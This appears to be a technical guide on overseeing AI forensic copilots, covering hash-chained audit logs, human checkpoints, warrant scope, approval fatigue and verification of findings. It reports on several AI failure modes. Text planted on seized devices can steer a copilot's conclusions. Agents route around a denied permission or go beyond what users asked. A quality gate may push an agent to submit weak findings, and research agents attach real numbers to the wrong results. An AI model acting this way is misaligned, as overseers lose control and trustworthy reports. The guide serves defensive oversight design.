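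CHARLIE works on written forensic reports rather than disk images. Among other tasks, it extracts facts such as the date, location and type of collision from about 2,000 traffic accident reports a year. It runs a separate search for each fact in each report, so extracting six facts from 2,000 reports takes 12,000 searches. It stores each answer with a link to its source report.

CHARLIE's model can choose only from a short list of internal operations: split up a request, search the local documents, run searches in parallel, build structured output and update stored results. It moves between stages according to a fixed plan. CHARLIE therefore has much less freedom than Mulder, which can pick any of its forensic operations in response to what it finds. CHARLIE's log records the results and some of the planning, including how the system classified the request and divided it into questions.

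A local model also makes it easier to show which model worked on a case. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes MODEXRE, a forensic system that classifies network traffic with conventional machine learning. MODEXRE freezes each tested model and checks its hash before using it on evidence. A laboratory could do the same with an open-weight language model. With a hosted model, the examiner can't hash the files and has to rely on the provider's version label.

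The main drawbacks of running a model locally are the hardware it needs and, at present, its lower accuracy. Mulder's developers tried Qwen3 235B, a much larger model from the same family as CHARLIE's, on a standard test case. In three runs it stated at most 5 per cent of the known facts exactly, against a median of 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Extracting a date from a written report, as CHARLIE does, is much easier than planning an investigation, so this result doesn't show that CHARLIE does its job badly. But a laboratory can't assume that a local model that can do CHARLIE's work can also do Mulder's.

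### An audit log that accepts only new entries

An examiner needs an audit log to reconstruct what the copilot did. Each entry in Mulder's log includes a hash of the tool's output, so if someone later changes a stored output, its hash will no longer match the entry. Mulder also uses the log to reject findings that cite tool calls that never took place.

"Append-only" describes what the software lets the model do. In the April version, Mulder kept the log as a text file in the case folder. The model had no operation for editing it, but a person with access to the folder could open the file and change an output's hash. Developers can make such a change detectable by chaining the entries.

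In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry number *i* is

hᵢ = H(content of entry *i*, hᵢ₋₁).

Here are three entries from the Marsh investigation, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USB stick last connected 11 March at 18:42 | 0000 | 7c1e |
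| 2 | Stick had drive letter E: | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Three client spreadsheets opened from E:\Clients | a94b | 03d8 |

Suppose someone changes 18:42 in entry 1 to 16:42, when Marsh was in a meeting. The hash of entry 1 is now, say, e5f0, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will see the mismatch. The forger can replace 7c1e with e5f0 in entry 2, but that changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the hash stored in entry 3. The forger has to update the stored hash in every later entry, and the final hash will no longer be 03d8.

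Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild its hash chain so that it's still consistent. The examiner therefore needs a copy of the final hash that this person can't change. She could send it to the other side's expert as soon as the run ends, or save it on write-once storage, where no one can replace a file.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested ways to detect tampering in simulated logs of 10,000 agent actions. They edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten positions. A plain log revealed none of the changes. A hash chain revealed every change except edits and deletions of the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. They closed this gap by sealing entries in batches and keeping a separate record of the hashes in each batch. To detect a complete second version of the log, they had to compare it with a hash published elsewhere,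 in their case on a blockchain.

Chaining adds almost no delay. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per action, so it would add less than a tenth of a second over 1,508 tool calls, the larger of the two figures for Mulder's best-known case. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They recommend a public blockchain only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on who should hold the record.

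Vela and Pellicer distinguish four levels of protection for custody records. The first is an ordinary access log, and the second adds a hash chain. The third adds digital signatures, which tie an entry to whoever holds the signing key. The fourth uses a distributed ledger, so no single custodian controls the record. They gave MODEXRE the second level, which can show that an entry has changed but not who changed it.

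It is unclear whether Mulder reaches this second level. SANS lists a "SHA-256 audit chain" among the features of the winning harnesses. *mulder* describes a hash for each output, made with a different function, BLAKE2b, and doesn't mention links between entries. Until an examiner confirms that the entries are chained, she can hash the complete log file when the run ends and store the hash elsewhere. This protects the finished log as well as a chain would, but it can't reveal a change made during the run.

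A log also has weaknesses that chaining can't fix. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine can't be trusted, and that a recorder misses any action that bypasses it. Mulder's ban on built-in tools therefore protects the log as well as the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder also deliberately omits the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and may contain private information. An examiner with such a log can see that the agent opened the jump lists after the registry, but she may have to infer why. She also needs to keep the outputs, since the hashes can only be used to confirm them, not to recreate them.

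### Trying the limits before a case

The examiner can test all five limits on a dummy case in a few minutes. She puts worthless files in the evidence folder and tells the copilot to delete one, save a note outside the case folder and open a web page. If the model declines, she has tested only the prompt, so she should also attempt the same actions directly, both through the harness and from the account that runs it. Each attempt should fail, and those that go through the harness should appear in the log. She should repeat the test after every update. The builders of FindEvil, the agent that came fourth in the contest, found two flaws in their own safeguards during development and published the fixes.

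### Why intact evidence can still lead to a wrong finding

A copilot can stay within all five limits and still mistake the backup drive for Marsh's USB stick. It reads the evidence without changing it, makes only permitted calls and writes only to the case folder. The hashes match, every link in the chain is correct, and the log accurately records what the copilot did, but the investigation is still mistaken.

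MODEXRE records every step on case evidence in a hash chain, from loading the data to writing the report. When Vela and Pellicer gave it a recording of traffic from their own computer, it classified all 111 events as malicious, although a manual check showed that the traffic was legitimate. They traced the problem to errors in the training and in how the system counted events. After they corrected these errors, it classified about 87 per cent of the events as normal. The hash chain could not have revealed the errors, because nobody had altered the record.

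*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that text placed on a seized device can steer a copilot's conclusions. The examiner should therefore treat everything on the device as untrusted input, including text that looks like a routine note or a system message. Breitinger and colleagues note that if the model can only read, the harm is confined to its conclusions, but if it can write files or use the network, the examiner's own systems are also at risk.

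The five limits protect the evidence and the workstation, but they do not guard against faulty reasoning. Matching hashes and an intact log can show that the copilot left the evidence unchanged and that nobody has altered the record since, but a laboratory should not cite them as support for the claim that Marsh copied the files.

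## Directing the plan and placing the checkpoints

An investigator can steer a copilot's reasoning at four points: in the brief before the run, in the plan before the copilot carries it out, at checkpoints during the run, and in the decision to stop. Mulder takes human direction mainly through the brief, which is optional, and its software handles the other three.

### Mulder's five phases and the tests between them

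The first two columns below follow *mulder*. The third gives a question a person could settle before the next phase begins, although Mulder doesn't pause for an answer.

| Phase | What Mulder does | What a person could decide at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Scans the evidence folder, sorts the files by type and identifies the separate computers | May we search every one of these devices? |
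| Extraction | Runs suitable forensic tools on each computer and indexes the results | Did a tool fail on a source that matters? |
| Cross-system analysis | Links events across computers, matches them to known attack techniques and merges duplicate findings | Which innocent explanations are missing? |
| Alternative narrative | Looks for evidence against the main account, tests other explanations and lists gaps in coverage | Is the evidence sufficient, or should the work go on? |
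| Report | Writes the account and exports technical indicators | Do I adopt these findings? |

In the three middle phases, Mulder divides the work among a planner, an executor that makes the tool calls, and an analyst. The user can assign a different model to each role, for example a cheaper one for routine calls.

Between phases, Mulder has checkpoints with fixed tests, which its developers call quality gates. The software checks that the agent has indexed enough sources, submitted findings, linked them to MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' methods) and called the tools that audit coverage. If a phase fails, Mulder repeats it up to a set limit, in some cases with instructions about what was missing.

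All these criteria concern the form of the work. If the agent in the Marsh case had mistaken the backup drive for the USB stick, it could still have met them by indexing enough sources, submitting a finding and calling the audit tools. A gate that requires findings might also lead an agent to submit a weak one when the evidence contains nothing of interest.

Human checkpoints would be most useful after the first, third and fourth phases. After the catalogue, the investigator can remove any device she has no authority to search, before a tool reads its contents in depth. After the cross-system analysis, she can add rival explanations for the next phase to test. After the alternative narrative, she can send the copilot back to work before it writes a polished report. Mulder runs the phases without these stops, so a laboratory would have to add the stops to the open-source harness. An investigator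 can also connect Mulder's tools to a chat application through MCP and request one step at a time.

### What goes into the brief

Mulder's brief is a text file named MULDER.md in the evidence folder. The harness inserts it into every phase, where it guides the choice of tools, the focus of the analysis and the framing of the report. The developers' example has two headings, one for what the investigators know and one for what they want to find out. A fuller brief for the Marsh case could look like this:

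- Question: Did anyone copy client files from this laptop to an external drive between 20 February and 13 March 2026?
- Established: Marsh resigned on 13 March (personnel file). The company issued her a backup drive (IT inventory, with serial number).
- Alleged: Her manager thinks she took the client list. Nobody has checked this.
- Scope: This laptop and these three weeks. No private email.
- Rival explanations: An automatic backup, copying with permission, a colleague who knew her password.
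- Stop when: Each explanation has evidence for or against it, or the laptop cannot settle it.

The copilot could catch the drive mix-up by comparing the serial number with the registry entry. A model can't work out from the laptop alone what the company issued to its staff.

The brief can also mislead the copilot. The example brief in *mulder* lists a suspect account, "jsmith", under what the investigators know. If the intruder really used another account, the agent may start with jsmith anyway. It will find activity there, as in any working account, and can build a plausible story from ordinary logons. The alternative-narrative phase receives the same brief, so the agent that should challenge this story may start from the same assumption.

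TRUDI, the runner-up in the Find Evil! contest, recovered from a misleading brief. Its builder, Trinity Harrison, is an incident responder who had little experience with AI before she entered. TRUDI investigated an intrusion across eight computers, while the server enforced more than fifteen gates. According to SANS, the incident briefing contained planted indicators (false technical clues). TRUDI searched for them, found nothing and rejected its own starting assumptions. Harshad Sadashiv Kadam, one of the judges, placed the correction at call 54 and considered it genuine.

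This is encouraging, but TRUDI faced a fairly easy kind of false lead, because a search for a planted indicator comes back empty, while a search for jsmith returns plenty of results. An empty result can also mislead if the log doesn't go back far enough or the tool can't read it, so a copilot that rejects its brief too readily will dismiss real leads.

As a precaution, an investigator can leave allegations out of the brief for a first run and add them for a second. A run with Claude Opus 4.6 on Mulder's standard test case takes 68 to 79 minutes, so there is often time for a second. Runs differ by chance, so one extra finding in the second run proves little. But if the copilot's findings implicate jsmith only when the brief names him, the investigator should recheck the evidence against him.

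### Keeping the search within a warrant

An employer can usually set the scope of an internal investigation itself, but the police often need a warrant. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment requires the warrant to specify what they may search and seize. Three appeals court decisions from 2026 show where a copilot could go wrong.

In *United States v. González-Arocho*, federal agents had a warrant for an iPhone 6s, identified by its model and serial number. The suspect had replaced it with an iPhone 13 on the same telephone number, and the agents searched that instead. Police1's *Right number, wrong phone* reports that the First Circuit ruled the search outside the warrant. The agents had noticed the mismatch beforehand, so the court rejected a good-faith defence, and the prosecution lost the evidence. A harness could prevent this error with a fixed test that stops the search if the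 device's serial number differs from the one in the warrant.

In *United States v. Deschambault*, officers searching a phone for evidence of drug dealing found videos that led to child sexual exploitation charges. According to Police1's *Searching cell phones*, the court upheld the search because the warrant covered videos and the officers were still within its limits. The officers later obtained a separate federal warrant to investigate the new offences. A copilot could find the first such video and start searching for others within seconds. It should stop at the first sign of a different crime so that a person can decide whether to seek a new warrant.

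Sometimes the warrant itself is too broad. In *United States v. Tew*, investigators searched a fraud suspect's Apple account under a warrant for "all information" about the scheme, including motive. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit provides guidance on police searches of cloud-based data* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit found the warrant unconstitutionally broad but upheld the convictions because the investigators had acted in good faith. A harness that enforced this warrant exactly would have given a copilot access to far too much data. The investigator has to narrow broad wording to specific dates, accounts and types of data before the run.

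Cellebrite says that Genesis, its agentic product, helps with this problem. According to the description of Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026), a podcast with Cellebrite's Matt Goeckel, Genesis lets investigators stay within the scope of a warrant while examiners stay in control. This is a vendor's claim, and the description doesn't explain how. A buyer should ask whether the software removes excluded data before the model processes it or only hides it from the answer, whether a search outside the permitted dates fails, and whether the log records the attempt.

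In its launch announcement, Cellebrite (2026) also claims that the investigator remains "in full control at every step" and that Genesis finishes some analyses in under 15 minutes that used to take weeks. At 30 seconds per decision, an investigator could approve at most 30 steps in that time, so "full control" probably doesn't mean approving every step.

Faster access can also remove an existing safeguard. Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones* explains that investigators typically sent a phone to a laboratory, where an expert picked out the data that the warrant covered. A Cellebrite product executive told the magazine that the company's AI will let investigators work directly with the data without waiting for the expert. The software or a new human checkpoint then has to do the expert's filtering.

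An instruction in the brief is too weak to enforce the limit on private email in the Marsh case. The examiner could instead export the permitted folders and give the copilot only those, but it would then have no access to deleted files and system records stored elsewhere on the disk.

### What people add when they edit a plan

Many agents can show their plan before they act. The experimental evidence for controlling agents by approving their plans is mixed, although this seems efficient because the investigator makes one decision instead of hundreds.

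*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo drafted a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. One group of participants had no control, another could edit the plan, a third could correct each action, and a fourth could do both.

Editing the agent's plan helped when the plan was bad in one task, but made good plans worse. In a currency task, the agent had put two transactions into a single step and so always missed one. Editing raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. In the three tasks where the original plan was perfect, editing reduced its average rating from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5. Correcting individual actions helped most in a travel task, where the plan was right but the agent often chose the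 wrong itinerary. The success rate in that task rose from about 5 per cent to more than 20. Over all six tasks, the agent got 54 per cent right alone and 56 per cent with both plan editing and action correction, which is not a reliable difference.

Participants also struggled to recognise a bad plan. For the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3 to 27 per cent judged the plan correctly, depending on the task and group. One participant mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine". Even with a perfect plan, the agent failed to produce a correct result in 235 of 717 cases.

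The agent in this study used a model that is now very old, and the participants were crowd workers doing errands, not forensic examiners. The specific percentages are therefore weak evidence about a current copilot. Plausible but wrong plans are probably still hard to spot, since a better model also writes more convincing plans.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, found a larger benefit when the user contributed knowledge that the agent lacked. Magentic-UI is an open-source research system in which a user edits and accepts a plan, and the agent returns for approval if it has to replan. They tested it on 162 general research tasks, with another language model acting as the user. The agent alone completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks. It completed 42.6 per cent with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9 per cent with one that ran on the same model as the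 agent but had extra information about each task. In the last case, the agent asked for help in only a tenth of the tasks.

The second simulated user had an unfair advantage because it was given a human-written plan for solving the task. It also supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of tasks, when the agent gave none, and unlike a human it never gets tired. Still, the comparison suggests that knowledge of the case can be worth more than general intelligence. An investigator who reviews a plan for the Marsh laptop should concentrate on information the model can't access, such as the company's rules on taking files home. This is more likely to help than reordering the tool calls.

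Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour. Most edited plans to add personal preferences. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but several saw no point in approving additions to a shopping cart or plan changes they had just requested. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action. A forensic checkpoint should likewise let the investigator redirect the copilot, for example by telling it to search the server logs first.

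### The arithmetic of approving every call

If an investigator spent 30 seconds approving each of the 1,508 tool calls in Mulder's run, her review would take about 12.6 hours. The run itself took 336 minutes, or 5.6 hours, so the whole job would take more than 18 hours if the copilot waited for each decision. SANS Institute gives a lower count of 773 calls for this case, which would still take her 6.4 hours to review.

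The 30-second figure is realistic. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four interfaces with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one interface to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent that handled emails, documents and purchases. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. The last column below multiplies the median decision time by 1,508 calls.

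| What the volunteer saw | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Time for 1,508 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 6.8 h |
| The exact inputs as well | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 9.8 h |
| Also the original restriction and a log in time order | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 16.2 h |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 13.9 h |

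Even the fastest review would take longer than Mulder's run, and at that speed the volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. More information made them slower and more accurate. The linked display's advantage over the plain log is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, and each volunteer made only 12 decisions, too few to show how attention declines over 1,508.

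A second experiment also found that having users approve each action offers limited protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who decided on each action individually let through 40 per cent of these overreaching actions.

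Another group of 35 set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the excessive requests they saw. Advance rules worked less well than approving each action, mainly because people postponed the decision. Yan later added participants to the rules group alone, which weakens the comparison. Participants in all three groups, including one where a model screened the requests first, reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that an investigator is in control.

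Outside the laboratory, many people stop reading approval requests or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set all actions to be approved automatically, and in 31, the requests showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A reviewer therefore could not tell from a log of 1,508 approvals whether anyone had considered each decision.

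### Which calls deserve a stop

A stop is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a call is a mistake, *q* the chance that the investigator notices, *L* the extra time lost if she finds out later, and *c* the time she spends on the review. She should stop the copilot when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

The following figures for the Marsh case are invented. A call to parse the jump lists has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, she would notice the mistake half the time if the agent stopped for her review, and repeating the work later would take 10 minutes. The stop saves 3 seconds on average but takes 30, so it isn't worthwhile. A call to open Marsh's private email has a 5 per cent chance of being a mistake, and sorting out the legal consequences would take 40 hours. If she would again notice half the time, this stop saves an hour on average, which easily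 justifies a review of several minutes.

The calls with a large *L* are those whose effects she can't cheaply undo or won't see later. They fall into four groups.

| Effect of the call | Example from the Marsh case | What the investigator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Widens the scope | Search the private mail folder | The exact restriction and any authority to go beyond it |
| Changes data | Repair a damaged database | Whether the program works on a spare copy |
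| Drops a hypothesis | Reject the automatic backup | What a backup would have left behind, and where the copilot looked |
| Closes a line of inquiry | Abandon the Pricing folder | Which relevant sources remain unread |

Existing tools cover the first two groups best. Magentic-UI has a preset label for each type of action: always, possibly or never irreversible. It asks the user about the first type, runs the last without asking, and has a separate language model decide whether to ask about the middle type. This works for uploading a file, but a copilot that drops a hypothesis changes nothing on the disk. It stops making calls about the backup, so the harness has nothing to intercept.

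A harness can solve this by giving the copilot a typed operation for closing a hypothesis. The copilot would have to register each rival explanation at the start, and it could close one only by stating a reason and citing the relevant tool calls. The harness would then hold the request to close until the investigator agreed. Mulder's fourth phase already lists suitable tools that the agent never ran and indexed sources that it never cited, and she could use that list when deciding whether to agree.

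A list of forbidden calls is not enough to enforce scope, because a call that is harmless on its own can complete a forbidden sequence. Suppose the copilot indexes Marsh's whole user folder early in the run, including her private email. Two hundred calls later, it searches the index for a client's name. The search looks routine, but it returns her private messages. To catch this, the harness has to track where the indexed text came from. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, and it detected 89 per cent of 120 violations in their tests. When they used it to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

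A refusal also has to cover more than one tool call. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. If the investigator refuses to let the copilot open the mail folder, the copilot may look for the same messages in a backup or a search cache. She should turn the refusal into a rule that the harness applies to every copy of the data. Yan's results suggest setting most such rules to "allow" or "never" before the run and keeping "ask" for the few cases that depend on what the copilot finds.

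If 20 of Mulder's 1,508 calls fell into the four groups and the investigator spent five minutes on each, she would need an hour and 40 minutes, compared with 12.6 hours to review every call. She would also have ten times as long for each decision.

### Deciding when to stop

Mulder finishes when it has passed its gates and written the report. It has then completed the procedure, but the investigator still has to decide whether the evidence answers the question. In some tasks, an agent gets a signal that it has succeeded, such as a password displayed at the end of a game. Forensic questions rarely come with such a signal, and Mozannar and colleagues note that without one, an agent has to work out for itself when to stop.

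A long run can be a sign that the agent is failing. In one of the web-browsing tests of Magentic-UI, successful tasks took a median of 114 seconds and failed ones took 237, probably because the agent kept trying new approaches. An investigator could limit the time or the number of tool calls for each line of inquiry and review the work when the copilot reaches the limit. The review is needed before drawing a conclusion because a hard question can also take a long time.

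The investigator can reasonably end the run when the copilot has tested every rival explanation that the permitted evidence can settle, and no remaining tool call is likely to change the decision that depends on the case. Before she concludes that something did not happen, the copilot must also have searched the places where that event would have left traces. In the Marsh case, the remaining work is then outside the laptop, and consists of examining the USB stick and asking Marsh's manager whether Marsh had permission.

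## Checking each finding against the evidence

An investigator checks a copilot's finding by asking, in order, whether the cited tool call happened, whether its output contains the stated value, whether that value supports the claim, and whether another explanation fits equally well. This order saves work because software can answer the early questions in seconds, while the later ones take a person's time.

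Suppose a copilot is working on Marsh's laptop again and submits the finding "the user copied the file at 14:02", citing call 212, in which it read the master file table. The file is a price list in her documents folder, and the date is 12 March, the day before she resigned. Her manager suspects she was gathering files to take with her. The finding is wrong, even though the timestamp is real.

| Question | Can code settle it? | "The user copied the file at 14:02" |
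|---|---|---|
| Did the cited tool call happen? | Yes | Yes, call 212 is in the audit log. |
| Does its output contain the stated value? | Yes, if the finding points to a particular record | Yes, the price list has a creation time of 14:02:17. |
| Does that value support the claim? | In part | Not fully. The time is in UTC, which makes it 10:02 in Marsh's office, and the record names no user. |
| Does another explanation fit as well? | No, but code can collect the evidence | Yes, a file-syncing program could have created the file. |

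### Did the cited tool call happen?

Code can check conclusively whether a cited tool call exists, and Mulder rejects any finding that cites one that doesn't. Mulder also checks that timestamps are in a standard format and blanks any that look fabricated, although *mulder* doesn't explain how the software recognises them.

The 14:02 finding passes because call 212 took place. It would also pass if the copilot had cited call 3 by mistake, since call 3 exists too. A finding can also cite the right call and misstate what the tool returned. When SANS announced the contest results, it described fabrication as "effectively ruled out" among the entries, which is fair only for invented citations.

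### Does its output contain the stated value?

A conventional program can compare a stated value with a tool's output without skipping lines. The contest entry *find-evil* by vinayvobbili (separate from the fourth-placed FindEvil) lists typical mistakes that agents make when they read outputs of 50,000 lines, such as changing the last number of an IP address or turning a .ru domain into a .com one. It passes the raw output to a program that extracts the addresses and domains. The agent then has to compare its own list with the program's and correct any differences.

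An investigator can check a finding against the evidence only if the finding points to a particular record. Logs often identify sources by short labels, which are useless without the table that links each label to a record. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that table is missing. They took 64 actions from the logs of AI agents that worked in a simulated bank. The agents had to list the inputs behind each action, using labels such as "in-3". Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the logs and tried to identify which earlier record the agent had cited as the source of a value, such as the account number for a payment. In 28 cases, the correct answer was that the record could not be identified from the log without the table.

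Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of the 28 cases and was right in 22. Luna named one in 21 cases and was right in 12. A test that only compared answers with the truth would have given Sonnet credit for its 22 lucky guesses. But an investigator with the same log could not tell them apart from the four wrong answers, or show a court why any of the 22 was true.

When Yun and colleagues supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Over all 64 cases, Sonnet's answers that matched the truth rose only from 46 to 49, but those that the evidence justified rose from 26 to 49. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with and without the table. Yun and colleagues removed the table on purpose, so their results don't show how often real logs lack one.

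If a tool's output is short, citing the call is enough. But the master file table of a Windows laptop can have several hundred thousand entries, so citing only the call leaves the investigator to find the right row herself. An identifier for each row would solve this. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) built such identifiers for phone databases in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*. Each identifier consists of the first eight characters of a hash of the device's identifier, file path and database name, followed by the table name and row number. Every name, address or time that the model extracts keeps the identifier of the row it came from.

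A strict comparison can also reject a correct finding. If the copilot had converted the price list's creation time and written "10:02 local time", a program searching call 212 for "10:02" would not have found it in that row. When a match fails, the investigator should therefore check the record rather than delete the finding.

### Does that value support the claim?

The master file table stores times in UTC, the international reference time. Suppose Marsh's office is in New York, which had switched to daylight saving time four days earlier and was four hours behind UTC. The recorded time of 14:02 would then be 10:02 local time, and anyone who checked where Marsh was at 14:02 in New York would be checking the wrong part of the day. An examiner who subtracted five hours, the winter difference, would be off by an hour.

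The record shows only that this copy of the price list was created at that time. It doesn't contain a person's name either. The evidence so far supports the finding "a copy of the price list appeared in Marsh's documents folder at 10:02 local time on 12 March".

Code can do part of this work. A harness could store the time zone and meaning of every timestamp field its tools return, convert all times to local time, and reject any finding that describes a creation time as a user's action. Someone first has to establish what each field means, for example with an experiment like the one Barnhart ran on her own note in the house fire case.

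Attaching a real value to the wrong description appears to be a common error. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments, and checked which run had produced each figure. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were real numbers that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source in the agent's files. After adjusting for their sampling method, they estimated that about 81 per cent of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

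In one paper, an agent reported that its method increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files was the time in seconds that a program step had taken. Another agent reported the score of the method it was trying to beat as its own method's score. A forensic copilot makes the same kind of mistake when it gives the backup drive's date as the USB stick's date.

The obvious automatic test, whether the number appears anywhere in the agent's files, is almost useless against this error. It accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the numbers that the annotators could not trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on each matching record, such as its column heading and file path. The program then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It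 calculates

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as well as the real number) / 11

and certifies the number only if *p* is at most 0.1 and the labels match well enough. If no decoy does as well, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the number passes. If even one does, *p* is 2/11, or about 0.18, and it fails.

The same test shows that a match for 14:02 alone is weak evidence. The decoys would be times such as 14:00 and 14:04, and on a disk with hundreds of thousands of timestamps, many of those would also match some record. The match is informative only when the record's labels also fit, meaning that 14:02 is the creation time of this file in this folder.

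The annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers that the strict program certified, but the program missed most of the numbers that could be traced. In a held-out sample from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it left 31 numbers uncertified, and the annotators could trace 19 of them. An investigator who deleted every finding that such a program could not verify would discard more true findings than false ones.

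Khatiwala and colleagues used GPT-4 on a forensic image of a Samsung phone from a Cellebrite training competition whose solutions were available. The image contained 61 apps and 2,864 databases. They processed 2,000 database rows and had the model extract items such as names and times. They then tested the links between those items, such as whether a given time belonged to a given app.

| What they measured | Result | What the result means |
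|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 40 of 42 (95%) | The paper reports this same fraction under three names. |
| Correct records after merging items | 24 of 26 (92%) | Merging used the row identifiers. |
| Correct links between items | 68 of 72 (94%) | This comes closest to testing whether a value supports a claim. |
| Share of the relevant evidence found | 100% | Khatiwala and colleagues assumed that the model had missed nothing, and they sampled only every sixth row. |
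| Chain-of-custody adherence | 100% | Every item kept its identifier. |

All four wrong links connected a genuine time or email address to an app without enough evidence. In one, GPT-4 attributed a timestamp of 02:29:19 on 25 June 2021 to Twitter, although the record lacked the information needed to tell which app it came from. Every item in the study could be traced correctly to its row, but this did not prevent the errors. The paper also gives a Twitter interaction at the same second as an example of a valid link, so its count of 68 correct links is a little doubtful.

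A complete and accurate output can also fail to support a negative claim. vinayvobbili's agent examined a compromised computer from SANS and listed its network connections. All of them led to internal addresses, so the agent concluded that the malware had no contact with an outside server. But the malware reached its operators through the company's proxy, a machine that passes on web traffic for others, and connections through a proxy don't show the final destination. The agent corrected itself after the extraction program found the outside domain in the text of a command. Every value in the agent's list was right, but it hadn't checked whether this record would show an outside connection if there was one. That mistake is easy to repeat, though this is the entrant's own account of a single case.

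### Does another explanation fit as well?

The price list's creation time is later than its last modification, so it is probably a copy. Marsh could have copied it by hand, or her file-syncing program could have downloaded it from the company's server and kept the old modification time. Both explanations fit everything in call 212.

Before looking, the investigator should write down what traces each of the two explanations would leave. If Marsh copied the file by hand, her account was logged on at 10:02 and there is probably an original in another folder. If the program downloaded it, the program's log should have an entry, and other files from the same server folder may have arrived within the same few minutes. Suppose 340 files appeared between 10:01 and 10:03. This makes the program more likely but doesn't prove it, because a person can also copy a whole folder at once.

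The syncing program's log could show whether Marsh or the program made the copy, but its format is undocumented. If nobody decodes it, the report should state that a copy of the price list appeared at 10:02 and that the laptop doesn't show which of them made it. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping "unresolved" as a separate status, recorded with the evidence the checker had at the time. If someone later decodes the log, the investigator can see which findings to reopen.

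A copilot can count the files, check the logon times and search the log. Listing the possible explanations is harder to automate, because nothing on the laptop shows whether the list is complete. For example, the company's IT department may have moved everyone's files to a new server that morning, and the quickest way to find out is to ask.

### How errors add up along a chain

Most findings depend on several steps, and one wrong step can make the result wrong. If each step has a chance *s* of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *s*ⁿ. For 20 steps that are each right 98 per cent of the time, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

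Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten and the copilot corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so the chance that all 20 steps are correct is about 96 per cent (0.998²⁰). These rates are illustrative.

The calculation assumes that an error in one step doesn't make another more likely, and that the check is equally likely to catch any error. Either assumption can be wrong. A copilot that misreads the time zone once will probably misdate every event in the case. If errors cluster like this, more than 67 per cent of chains may be free of error, but the others contain many errors that are consistent with each other and so look like corroboration.

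The more serious problem is that a check can miss an error for the same reason the copilot made it. In the last column below, half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. The checker catches none of those and nine in ten of the rest, which leaves an error rate of 1.1 per cent per step.

| Dependent steps | No check | Check catches nine errors in ten | Same check, but it shares half of the copilot's misunderstandings |
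|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 96% | 80% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% | 58% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 33% |

Among 20-step chains, the shared misunderstandings raise the proportion that are faulty from 4 to 20 per cent, so a check's independence matters as much as its quality.

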